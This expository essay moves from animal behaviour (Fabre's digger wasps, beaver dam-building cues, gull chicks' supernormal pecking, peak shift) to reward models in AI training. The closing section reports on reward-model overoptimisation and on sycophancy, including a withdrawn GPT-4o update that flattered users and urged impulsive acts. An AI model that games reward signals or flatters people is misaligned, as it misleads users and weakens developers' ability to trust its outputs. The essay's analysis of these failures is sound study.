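The observations of vacuum activity have held up better than the stored-energy explanation for it. In his chapter in *How Animals Communicate* (1977), George Barlow accepts that there are many examples of animals performing complex actions with no obvious stimulus, though it is difficult to rule out a faint one that the observer missed. These examples suggest that a nervous system can produce the whole movement with little or no outside guidance, and this doesn't require stored energy.

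### Fabre's wasps

The best-known story of a mindless routine is about a digger wasp, and most people who tell it leave out half of the evidence. The wasp stocks her burrow with paralysed crickets for her larvae to eat. She drags a cricket to the entrance, leaves it there, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the popular version, she repeats this however many times the experimenter moves the cricket.

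In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced this account to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and she went into her burrow alone every time. The other wasps he tested in that colony were just as persistent. But when he tried a second colony of the same species some distance away, one wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three trials and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner than others. The next day, at a third site, the wasps went in alone every time. Fabre concluded that the flexible wasps were a minority, but he didn't explain how he knew.

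George and Elizabeth Peckham, two American entomologists, tried the test on a related species that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day, their wasp took the grasshopper straight in on the fifth trial. On the next day she did so after they had moved it four times, and on the last day only after going in alone seven times. She could break out of the routine, but she showed no sign of remembering the solution from one day to the next.

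*The Science of Life* (1931), a popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, reported Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a book about the brain that listed *The Science of Life* as a reference. He left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, which made the story harder to check. The writer Douglas Hofstadter took it from Wooldridge and coined the word "sphexish", after the wasp's Latin name, for mechanical behaviour that looks intelligent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to ask whether humans might be sphexish too. Keijzer lists other philosophers and scientists who repeated it as a fact about digger wasps.

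Later tests gave mixed results. In a 1941 study, the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends got wasps of another genus, *Ammophila*, to repeat the visit up to twenty times before they pulled the caterpillar in. Walter Teschner confirmed that maximum in 1959, but a second species of *Ammophila* gave up the extra visit after three or four trials. In the most systematic test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it, five stopped looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

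Keijzer is right that endless repetition is not the rule, but it is common. Of the 27 wasps whose behaviour decided the outcome of Brockmann's test, 12 (44%) never changed their behaviour in fifteen trials. The repeated visit to the burrow also probably has a use. Teschner saw that some wasps go inside to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. A wasp that skipped the visit would have to learn to turn at the entrance instead. Brockmann thought that the routine prevents prey from getting stuck in the burrow. In the wild, people rarely move a wasp's prey, and an extra trip inside probably does her little harm.

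Other digger wasp behavior is far more complex. Jeremy Field and colleagues (2025) studied wild *Ammophila* on heathland in Surrey, England, where each mother digs a separate burrow for every egg and returns days later with more caterpillars. According to Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, the mothers could keep track of up to nine nests at once, in bare sand that often held hundreds of other females' nests. Only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries, or about 19, went to another female's nest. The mothers generally fed their young in order of age, and if one died, they laid a new egg in its nest and moved that nest to the end of the feeding order.

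The team also swapped some of the first caterpillars for larger ones, and the mothers then waited longer before bringing more food. According to the study's abstract, they waited because they had checked the larvae again, so the delay isn't evidence that they remembered how much each larva had received. Their memory for places and feeding order is still impressive. These wasps belong to the same genus as the ones Baerends observed repeating the same steps twenty times, so a rigid step in one routine is poor evidence about the rest of an animal's behavior.

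### How fixed is fixed?

Many action patterns look identical each time mainly because they are short. *How “Fixed” is the Fixed Action Pattern?* (1974), a review by Wolfgang Schleidt, examines how much they vary. Barlow cites Schleidt's estimate that most of them last between 0.1 and 10 seconds, typically about one second. At that length, even a large relative difference is hard to see. When researchers filmed the courtship displays of ducks in the 1950s, other biologists took the small differences in timing as proof that the displays were fixed.

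A fairer measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the studies Barlow collected, the coefficient for a pattern's duration was usually about 15% to 35%, and rarely below 1.5%. If a display lasts one second on average and has a coefficient of 25%, roughly a third of performances will be shorter than 0.75 seconds or longer than 1.25. That is about as variable as other biological systems.

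Barlow therefore proposed the name "modal action pattern" in 1968. The mode is the most common value in a set of measurements, and the name implies that a movement has a recognisable typical form around which individual performances vary. The name can also be used without assuming what causes the movement or whether the animal can change it.

Barlow's figures probably overstate how much each animal varies, because most of the studies pooled several individuals. One researcher estimated that 98% of the variation in the display of a population of lizards was between individuals and 2% within them. In another lizard, *Anolis aeneus*, the final bob of each male's push-up display varied too little to detect on film at 24 frames per second, so some patterns can be called "fixed", at least in a single animal.

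For behaviour that outlives its purpose, regular timing matters less than how the animal responds when the situation changes halfway through. Barlow separates the claim that an animal can finish the movement without further outside information from the claim that it ignores such information even when it is available and important. Earlier writers had treated these as one claim. A practised typist can finish a word with her eyes shut, but may well stop if someone shouts.

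The goose's behaviour supports the claim that the pull does not need the egg. It also gives some support to the claim about ignoring information, since losing the egg did not stop her, but other events might have. Barlow could name only two similar cases, the courtship of a butterfly and the sexual behaviour of a newt. When the biologist Judy Stamps suddenly brought a rival close to a male *Anolis* lizard in the middle of his final bob, he usually finished it but often broke off. This was only a pilot experiment with tame males, but it suggests that even a very regular movement can be interrupted.

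### A controller that has lost its egg

The goose's pull may itself depend on feedback. A feedback controller compares what it senses with a set value and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with temperature. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration based on work by R. S. Marken, treats the goose as a controller that keeps the egg pressing against the back of her bill. The user moves a mouse to keep a cursor on a target, until the program suddenly disconnects the mouse from the cursor. For a while afterwards, the user and a simulated controller continue making movements that would have kept the cursor on target.

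A simple equation shows why a controller would carry on. Suppose that the goose draws her bill back at a speed

*v* = *k*(*r* − *p*)

where *r* is the pressure she maintains, *p* is the pressure she feels and *k* sets how strongly she reacts. If *r* is 10 units, *p* is 6 and *k* is 1, her bill moves at 4 centimetres per second. When the egg disappears, *p* falls to zero and the speed rises to 10. The difference that drives the movement has grown, so the controller pulls harder.

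A fly normally steadies itself by turning with a pattern of stripes that moves past it. In an experiment Beer describes, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees and glued it in place, so that movement to the left looked like movement to the right. As soon as the fly moved, it began to spin in small circles, because every correction made the apparent error worse, and it kept spinning until it was exhausted. The fly was responding to feedback the whole time rather than completing a fixed sequence of movements.

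Marken's demonstration shows that a controller can behave like the goose, but the goose may work differently. Both accounts predict that her head will follow the usual path to the nest, so watching it can't distinguish them. Recording the activity of her neck muscles as the egg vanishes would be more informative. If she is controlling pressure on her bill, the muscles should pull harder almost at once, whereas under a fixed programme the commands to them should stay much the same. The bill's speed alone could mislead, because without an egg to push it will speed up even if the commands don't change. If the muscles didn't respond, that would rule out control of pressure, but she could still be controlling something else, such as the path of her bill.

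A more general test is to disturb the movement and see what the animal keeps constant. Pellis and colleagues did this with the judder, a rapid back-and-forth movement that male field crickets make when they confront each other. Six pairs of crickets juddered on a flat floor and six on a floor that sloped at 30 degrees. On the slope they held their legs and bodies differently, yet the distance and speed of the movement stayed much the same. Pellis and colleagues conclude that the variation serves to keep other features constant, and they think the goose does something similar when an egg lies closer to the nest or below it.

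The crickets compensated for the slope, which is evidence that the judder is not a fixed list of muscle commands. But the slope was there before each judder began, so a cricket could have adjusted its posture first and then performed a fixed movement. To show that feedback guides the judder itself, an experimenter would have to tilt the floor during a judder.

If the controller account is correct, the goose is controlling a proxy, the pressure on its bill, and still has no goal. The goose normally feels that pressure while rolling an egg back to the nest, and maintaining it is useful only while the egg is there.

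### Beavers and the sound of water

A beaver's dam deepens the water around its lodge, which helps keep predators out. Popular accounts claim that the sound of running water makes beavers build, relying mainly on experiments by the Swedish biologist Lars Wilsson. According to Gizmodo's *How to Manipulate a Beaver*, Wilsson raised young beavers apart from their parents, and they built dams with the usual techniques when he released them into running water, but did not build in still or silent water. When he played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, they built over the loudspeaker.

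*How to Manipulate a Beaver* adds that beavers piled mud and sticks against a concrete wall with a loudspeaker inside it. When water escaped silently through a clear pipe and the sound of water came from a loudspeaker elsewhere, they covered the loudspeaker and ignored the leak. Accounts differ on what the beavers built. Gizmodo says the structures typically weren't dams, whereas Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* describes a dam on a dry floor.

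An experiment in Hartman's *Analysis of Conditions Leading to the Regulation of Water Flow* (1975) partly supports the story. Hartman recorded the activity of one young beaver in and out of an experimental pond and compared it with the water level, temperature, flow, time of day and sounds. The beaver did not respond systematically to changes in the water level, although a deeper pond is the usual benefit of a dam. It made great efforts to avoid flowing water. When Hartman separated the flow from its sound, the beaver avoided changes in sound, especially the sounds of flowing water.

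Sound does seem to matter, and water level mattered less to this beaver than one might expect. But Hartman studied a single young animal, and it reacted to other sounds too, so the claim that beavers simply dam the sound of running water oversimplifies the result.

The goose repeated one movement after its object had gone. If the accounts of Wilsson's work are accurate, his beavers instead varied their movements, fitting their building to a wall in one case and a flat floor in another, while responding to the same cue. They may have been working to make the noise stop, much as a controller would. One could test this by turning the loudspeaker down a little each time they added mud. If they stopped building once it was quiet, even though their pond was still draining through a silent pipe, that would show they were skilfully controlling the sound.

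## Supernormal stimuli: cues that beat the real thing

Wilsson's beavers reportedly covered a loudspeaker and ignored a leak, but the leak was silent, so it lacked the usual sound of running water. With a supernormal stimulus, the animal responds more strongly to something artificial or exaggerated even when the natural object has all its usual features.

The most famous example comes from herring gull chicks. An adult has a yellow bill with a red spot near the end of the lower half. A hungry chick pecks at the spot, and the parent brings up half-digested food and holds it between the tips of its bill. A newly hatched chick has to find the bill without having seen one before.

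### The striped red rod

To find out what newly hatched chicks look for, Tinbergen and his co-worker A. C. Perdeck showed them a series of model gull heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962) summarises several of the results, which they published in 1950. Changing the shape of the head or the bill tip made no difference, and neither did removing the head altogether. But a long, thin bill drew more pecks than a normal one, and so did a bill with a small bump on it.

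Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, describes the most effective object as a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip. The rod looked nothing like a gull, but Tinbergen and Perdeck suggested that it could exaggerate what a chick is ready to see. They proposed that a chick first sees its parent's bill from below, so the bill looks narrow and the spot looks like a long red streak. They thought the white rings helped by adding contrast. They did not test statistically whether the rod's lead could be due to chance.

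### The red spot and the black one

In an experiment that Tinbergen published in 1948, chicks saw yellow-billed models with patches of various colours in various positions. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, though later writers often cite the experiment as evidence that chicks prefer red.

Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford, and they eventually reached the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate. Ten Cate compared the sheets with what Tinbergen published over the years. The chicks had seen the red-patched model more often than any other, and Tinbergen later blamed this for the unexpected result and adjusted his figures. His suspicion was reasonable, because chicks lose interest in a model they see repeatedly.

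Tinbergen's later accounts moved further and further from the data. He eventually described an experiment he had never carried out, in which the chicks saw every model equally often. Equal presentation needs no correction, so his readers had no reason to suspect he had corrected his results. Tinbergen (1955), in *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, cites his 1948 article for the finding that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at any red object within reach, and does not mention the black patch there. He then quotes a letter from a ten-year-old radio listener in Cheshire. Her little sister had walked up to a tame young gull by the sea, and it had pecked her hard on a bright red scab on her knee.

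Textbooks simplified the story again. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* calls the red dot "necessary" for pecking, which can't be right if a black patch drew more pecks. It adds that chicks responded more to a pencil with a red eraser than to an accurate model head without a red dot. This is evidence that red matters, but not that chicks prefer a pencil to a gull, because the model lacked the dot, one of a gull's main attractions.

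Some of ten Cate's students suggested repeating the work. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) describes two experiments with replicas of the original models, and Machteld reproduces the results. In the first, the researchers showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done. Red was not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. In the second, they showed all the models equally often. Red moved to first place, and the other models kept their ranking.

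Tinbergen had therefore guessed the cause of the black result correctly, and his corrected figures are reasonably close to the new ones. Acronym Required's *Gulled?* (2009) compares the retellings to a game of telephone and questions whether the flaws matter, given that the main finding held up. They matter for judging how strong the preference is, because a few extra showings were enough to move red out of first place, which readers of the textbook version would find hard to guess.

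### Taking the rod apart

Ross-Smith tested the striped rod on chicks of the lesser black-backed gull, a close relative that also has a red spot. In one experiment, she showed each of 31 incubator chicks, which had never seen a parent, three objects for 30 seconds at a time. The chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average, about 27% more than a flat card head in profile (17.1). They pecked a card model of the head from below only 16.2 times. This counts against Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation, because chicks ready for the view from below should have pecked that model more than the profile.

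In a second experiment, with 22 chicks, she gave the ordinary model head one feature of the rod at a time.

| Object | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow spot | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The stripes accounted for most of the gain. The four separate gains total about 11 pecks, close to the rod's actual lead of 10.5. This suggests that a chick responds to each feature separately and adds the responses together, rather than comparing what it sees with a stored picture of a parent. An experimenter can then draw more pecks than a real bill does by combining more of the effective features than any parent has.

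The rod does not always draw clearly more pecks than the ordinary head. In a third experiment, Ross-Smith added heads that had three of the rod's four features. The ordinary head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The ordinary head had drawn only half as many pecks in the second experiment. Ross-Smith's explanation is that so many attractive models raised the chicks' general level of pecking. If she is right, the size of a supernormal effect depends partly on what else the animal has just seen.

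It is puzzling that the stripes work so well, because no gull has white stripes on its bill. Ross-Smith thinks they may look like food to the chicks. In their first week, gull chicks eat soft prey such as worms and small fish, and on Flat Holm they get many ragworms, which are reddish and segmented. She also cites an earlier study in which chicks peeped at model heads but were fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. The chicks took the rods for food, according to that study. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* suggests that chicks of this related species are specially adapted to respond to fish-like objects attached to the beak.

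If the food explanation is correct, the chick may respond to the rod more as an improved worm than as an improved parent. A better test would then compare the rod with a live ragworm instead of a gull's head. Ross-Smith accepts that her results don't rule out the alternative, that the rod happens to excite the chick's nervous system for no useful reason.

### Laughing gulls

Hailman found no sign of a supernormal bill in laughing gulls, an American species whose bill has no red spot. In June 1959 he and his wife took chicks from their nests on an island off North Carolina, held cardboard heads in front of them for a minute each, and counted pecks. Nine chicks saw five bill shapes. The normal bill drew 26.8 pecks a minute and the long, thin one 20.7. The difference was not statistically significant, and a supernormal bill would have drawn more pecks than the normal one. A short bill and one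 with a rounded tip drew only about 10 each.

Yet Ross-Smith cites Hailman's later work, from 1967, as evidence that laughing gull chicks do show a supernormal response. Differences in the chicks' experience may explain the conflict. Some of Hailman's 1959 chicks were still wet from the egg, while others were already growing flight feathers and had been taking food from their parents for weeks. In one of Ross-Smith's tests with chicks from the nest, the heavier and presumably older ones pecked less at flat models and more at realistic heads. Experience with a real parent may shift a chick's preferences back towards what a parent looks like.

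Hailman also tried a model of a herring gull's head on his laughing gull chicks. They pecked at it 5.9 times a minute, compared with 23.3 for a detailed model of their own species' head. But they aimed at the herring gull's red spot as well as the bill tip, although their own parents have no such spot.

### Eggs that are too big

Ground-nesting birds often prefer eggs too large for them to have laid. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen describes offering oystercatchers three eggs: one the size of their own, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as long and wide as the gull's, with eight times the volume. They usually chose the largest. Oystercatchers also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three.

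Gerard Baerends, who had tested *Ammophila* wasps in 1941, later made a much larger study of gulls. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about 200 fake eggs with different patterns and also made glass, square and giant ones. He and his students took them to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling in the 1950s and 1960s. In a typical test, they put two fake eggs on the rim of a nest to see which one the gull would roll in first.

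Many gulls favour one side of the nest, whatever lies there, which complicates this test. Baerends used this habit to measure how strongly they preferred one egg to another. He put the less attractive egg on the favoured side and found how much larger the other had to be before the gull chose it. He could then compare the effect of size with that of colour or speckling, since each had to overcome the same habit. Herring gulls preferred eggs larger than normal. Ross-Smith also lists supernormal responses to egg size or colour in greylag geese and pied flycatchers.

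An oystercatcher may try to sit on a giant egg, but it will only find one in its nest if a biologist has put it there. However, other animals can exploit this kind of preference. Ross-Smith gives the example of the cuckoo chick, whose large, colourful mouth and intense begging may stimulate its foster parents more than their own young do, though she notes that researchers disagree about this.

### Why the favourite can be something new

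The ancestors of these birds never met a striped rod or a giant egg, so selection can't have favoured a liking for either specifically. One explanation comes from experiments on learning. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, but not at a slightly yellower one. When he tested them on a range of colours, they pecked most at about 540 nanometres. Psychologists call this shift in preference away from the unrewarded colour "peak shift".

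A small calculation shows how it can happen. Place the possible cues on a line, with the rewarded cue at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1. Animals respond to similar things in similar ways, so suppose that reward creates a bell-shaped tendency to respond, centred on 0. Suppose also that the lack of reward creates a bell-shaped tendency to hold back, centred on −1 and half as strong. If both curves have a width (standard deviation) of 1, the response to a cue at position *x* is

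*R*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) − ½ exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2)

This gives 1 − 0.303 = 0.697 at the rewarded cue and a maximum of 0.959 − 0.218 = 0.741 at *x* = 0.29. The top of a bell curve is nearly flat, so moving a little to the right barely reduces the animal's tendency to respond, while its tendency to hold back falls quickly. The animal therefore responds about 6% more strongly to a cue it has never encountered than to the rewarded one.

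The effect is limited to cues between 0 and about 0.6, which draw a stronger response than the rewarded one. At *x* = 1 the response is down to 0.54. Raising the tendency to hold back from 50% to 90% of the strength of the tendency to respond moves the peak from 0.29 to about 0.50.

A chick fresh from an incubator has had no such training, but natural selection could have produced similar curves, since chicks got fed for pecking at bills and wasted effort pecking at anything else. Ross-Smith reports that some researchers regard supernormal responses and peak shift as essentially the same, while others see a continuum from inborn to learned responses.

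### No reason to set a limit

Peak shift seems too small to explain why an oystercatcher would prefer an egg more than eight times the volume of its own, unless the curves are very wide. A second possible cause doesn't require the animal to inhibit any response.

Suppose a gull's eggs are 7 centimetres long, and the only other things it might roll into its nest are pebbles of 3 to 5 centimetres. One gull follows the rule "take the biggest" and another "take whatever is closest to 7 centimetres". Both choose the egg every time, so selection cannot favour the second gull over the first. If the first rule is easier for a nervous system to carry out, it may well be the one that evolves. The gulls behave differently only when something larger than an egg turns up, which the first gull takes instead of the egg. Foxes may lack a limit on killing for the same reason, and a network that scores a language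 model's answers may lack a limit on how much it rewards flattery.

The two causes make different predictions. Peak shift alone should make the response strongest a little beyond the normal range and then weaker, whereas a preference with no limit should make it keep rising until the animal can no longer see or handle the object. Ross-Smith's chicks fit the first pattern better, at least for thickness. They pecked 13.3 times at a rod 1 millimetre thick, 18.6 times at rods of 3 and 4.5 millimetres, and 15.7 times at one of 12 millimetres. The effect of stripes also had a limit. When ten chicks could choose between a plain red strip of card and one with three white stripes 3 millimetres wide, they pecked the striped one 16.3 times on average and the plain one 1.4 times. But chicks showed no overall preference for stripes along the whole length over three stripes.

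Ross-Smith points out that sustained pecking uses energy, and that a chick must also turn its attention from the bill to the food. A bill that was too attractive could interfere with feeding, which might be part of the reason adult gulls have not evolved white stripes. Another reason she gives is that the red spot's colour and size vary with the adult's condition, so the spot also carries information for a mate, which white stripes might not.

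Some preferences seem to have had even less to limit them because they are for features the species doesn't have. Ross-Smith cites experiments on the least auklet, a small seabird whose males have no crest. Females preferred males with an artificial crest like those of two related species.

### Simulated females and long tails

In 1993 the zoologists Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak used artificial neural networks to study where such preferences come from. Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* explains that the input to a network represented a male bird with a certain tail length, and the strength of its output represented the female's response. Enquist and Arak trained the networks by making small random changes and keeping those that improved recognition, a procedure that mimics natural selection.

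The networks came to respond more strongly to some exaggerated signals than to those they had evolved to recognise. Enquist and Arak had not built in this preference, and it did not help the networks with their task. It could still affect how males evolve. If females respond most to a tail slightly longer than any male has, males with longer tails will mate more often, and tails will lengthen over the generations. Darwin had explained such ornaments by female choice but could not explain well why females were choosy. Enquist and Arak's explanation is that the choosiness can start as a side effect of learning to recognise a mate.

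Critics objected that such simple networks may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals, and so can't establish general principles of perception. They also argued that the networks' response to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel either peak shift or supernormal responses. The networks were small. One that Enquist and Arak used a year later to study symmetrical signals had 15 artificial neurons, which received input from a seven-by-seven grid of simulated light-sensitive cells.

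The outcome of a simulation like this also depends on which errors selection penalises. If the networks had been penalised for responding to overlong tails, they might have evolved to reject them. The simulations are therefore good evidence that selection for recognition can produce a preference for exaggeration as a by-product, but weak evidence about why any particular bird has that preference.

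Experiments on live birds are more convincing evidence that the preference exists. In a 1982 experiment that Ross-Smith cites, Malte Andersson lengthened the tails of male widowbirds, and females favoured them over males with normal tails. This does not show why the females preferred longer tails, which may normally be a sign of a healthy male. If so, the females were applying a good rule to birds that Andersson had altered.

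### Sweets and pornography

Some beetles try to mate with beer bottles, and human products could exploit similar gaps between a cue and what it normally signals. Sweets and pornography are the usual examples, though the evidence is better for food than for pornography.

Newborn babies prefer sweet liquids to plain water, so people don't have to learn to like sweetness. Experimental evidence also suggests that modern food can make people eat more than they need. In a 2019 trial at the US National Institutes of Health, led by Kevin Hall, 20 adults spent two weeks on ultra-processed food and two weeks on minimally processed food, eating as much as they liked. On the ultra-processed diet, they ate about 500 calories a day more and gained nearly a kilogram. The researchers had matched the meals on offer for sugar, so extra sugar can't explain the difference. The trial supports the general idea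 that some manufactured foods get people to overeat, but testing the specific claim that sweets are a supernormal version of fruit would require comparing the two directly.

Ross-Smith cites a 2006 study by Costa and Corazza as evidence that people prefer exaggerated versions of certain human physical features. She is more cautious about the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's suggestion that art appeals to people for the same reason.

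The argument that pornography is a supernormal stimulus conflates two claims. The first, that sexual images arouse people even though an image can't lead to children, is well established. It is a clear case of decoupling, but it only makes the image an effective dummy, like a cardboard gull's head. The second claim is that the images arouse people more than a real partner does, as the striped rod outdid the head. The label "supernormal" depends on this second claim, and writers who use the label mostly assert the claim by analogy with the animal experiments.

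The amount of pornography people watch is not enough to show that it is a supernormal stimulus, because it is also cheap, private and available at any hour. Baerends faced a simpler version of this problem when a gull rolled in the egg on its favourite side. He had to separate the egg's appeal from the convenience of its position, and viewing figures don't allow the same separation for pornography.

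## Exaggerated cues in AI: reward models and flattery

Baerends learned which eggs gulls prefer by offering them two at a time. Companies that build chatbots learn what people prefer in much the same way, by showing someone two answers to the same question and asking which is better. People can't judge every answer a language model produces during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

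A reward model resembles the chick's response to bills. It scores answers by features that accompanied good answers in the comparisons people made. An answer with more of those features than any good answer had may score higher than they do.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number, *r*, instead of text. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

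*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. If a person chose A but the network scores B higher, gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise A's score relative to B's.

People's comparisons constrain the network's scores only for answers fairly similar to those they compared. The network also scores all other answers, and those scores may be badly wrong.

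### Searching for high scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes *n* answers to a question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the top one. Developers can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They often subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so that training maximises

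average score − KL/*s*

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved. To calculate it, take an answer from the trained model, divide its probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average the result over many answers. The strength *s* sets how much movement a higher score is worth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution to this problem: multiply each answer's original probability by exp(*s* × *r*), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

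Both methods favour whatever scores highest, whether or not the score is right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Similarly, a gull's preference for the biggest egg works well until someone offers it a giant one. Training then lengthens the answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better.

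### A gold score that rises and falls

Measuring this effect would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It chose one answer from each pair, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores. As the proxy score climbed, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

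For best-of-n sampling, this curve fitted the results:

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b*·*d*)

Here *R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence. The number *a* is the rate at which the gold score first improves as *d* grows, and *b* determines how quickly that rate falls. The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, which reaches zero at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Up to that point, picking higher-scoring answers improves them on balance. Beyond it, the harm from answers that score well without being better outweighs the improvement, and at *d* = *a*/*b* the whole gain is gone.

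With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25, when *d* = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the peak corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 lowers the gain to 1.16. The gain would not reach zero until *n* was roughly 200 billion, so over-optimisation by this method can reduce the gain quite slowly.

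Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they fitted a slightly different curve, *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

Gao and colleagues blame the fall mainly on answers outside the range on which the proxy was reliable, because random error in the proxy cannot easily explain it. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves of the same spread, the gold score would keep rising, but only half as fast as the proxy score. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness.

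Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had also expected the larger model to over-optimise sooner. They tried only two sizes and considered both models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Some newer training methods learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, but they still have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

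Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not find a neat rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion weights and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their account, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While *K* is the smaller of the two, more optimisation helps. Once it exceeds log *M*, the data are the limit, and further optimisation risks making the answers worse. The safe amount of optimisation therefore depends on how many comparisons the reward model has learned from.

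Adding comparisons brings steeply diminishing returns. If the formula is exact, increasing their number 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The formula is less certain than the general pattern of diminishing returns, because a plain log *M* fitted the results for the smallest proxies almost as well. It also gives only the height of the peak, not how far the gold score falls afterwards. The judge in these experiments was a model rather than a person.

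Developers can also change the design of the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three designs by using each to choose the best of up to 405 answers. The gold model gave the highest scores to the answers chosen by a redesigned version and the lowest to those chosen by the standard Bradley–Terry design. But the Bradley–Terry design scored its own choices higher than the other two scored theirs, so a developer who compared the designs by their own scores would have picked the worst one.

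### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

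The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably added to the problem because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. The company calls this an early assessment and does not report removing the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

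The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery before release and released the update because of the users' response. If those users liked the flattery itself, the training signal had measured their approval correctly, though they may also have liked other things about the update.

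### Do people prefer flattery?

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes flattery as a way for models to exploit quirks in the people who evaluate them. Researchers can measure whether people have such a quirk more easily than they can measure how training exploits it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets of human comparisons. They used an automated judge to score how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. The judge matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

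People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected from paid workers, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9% and equally agreeable in the rest. That gap of 10.6 percentage points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries.

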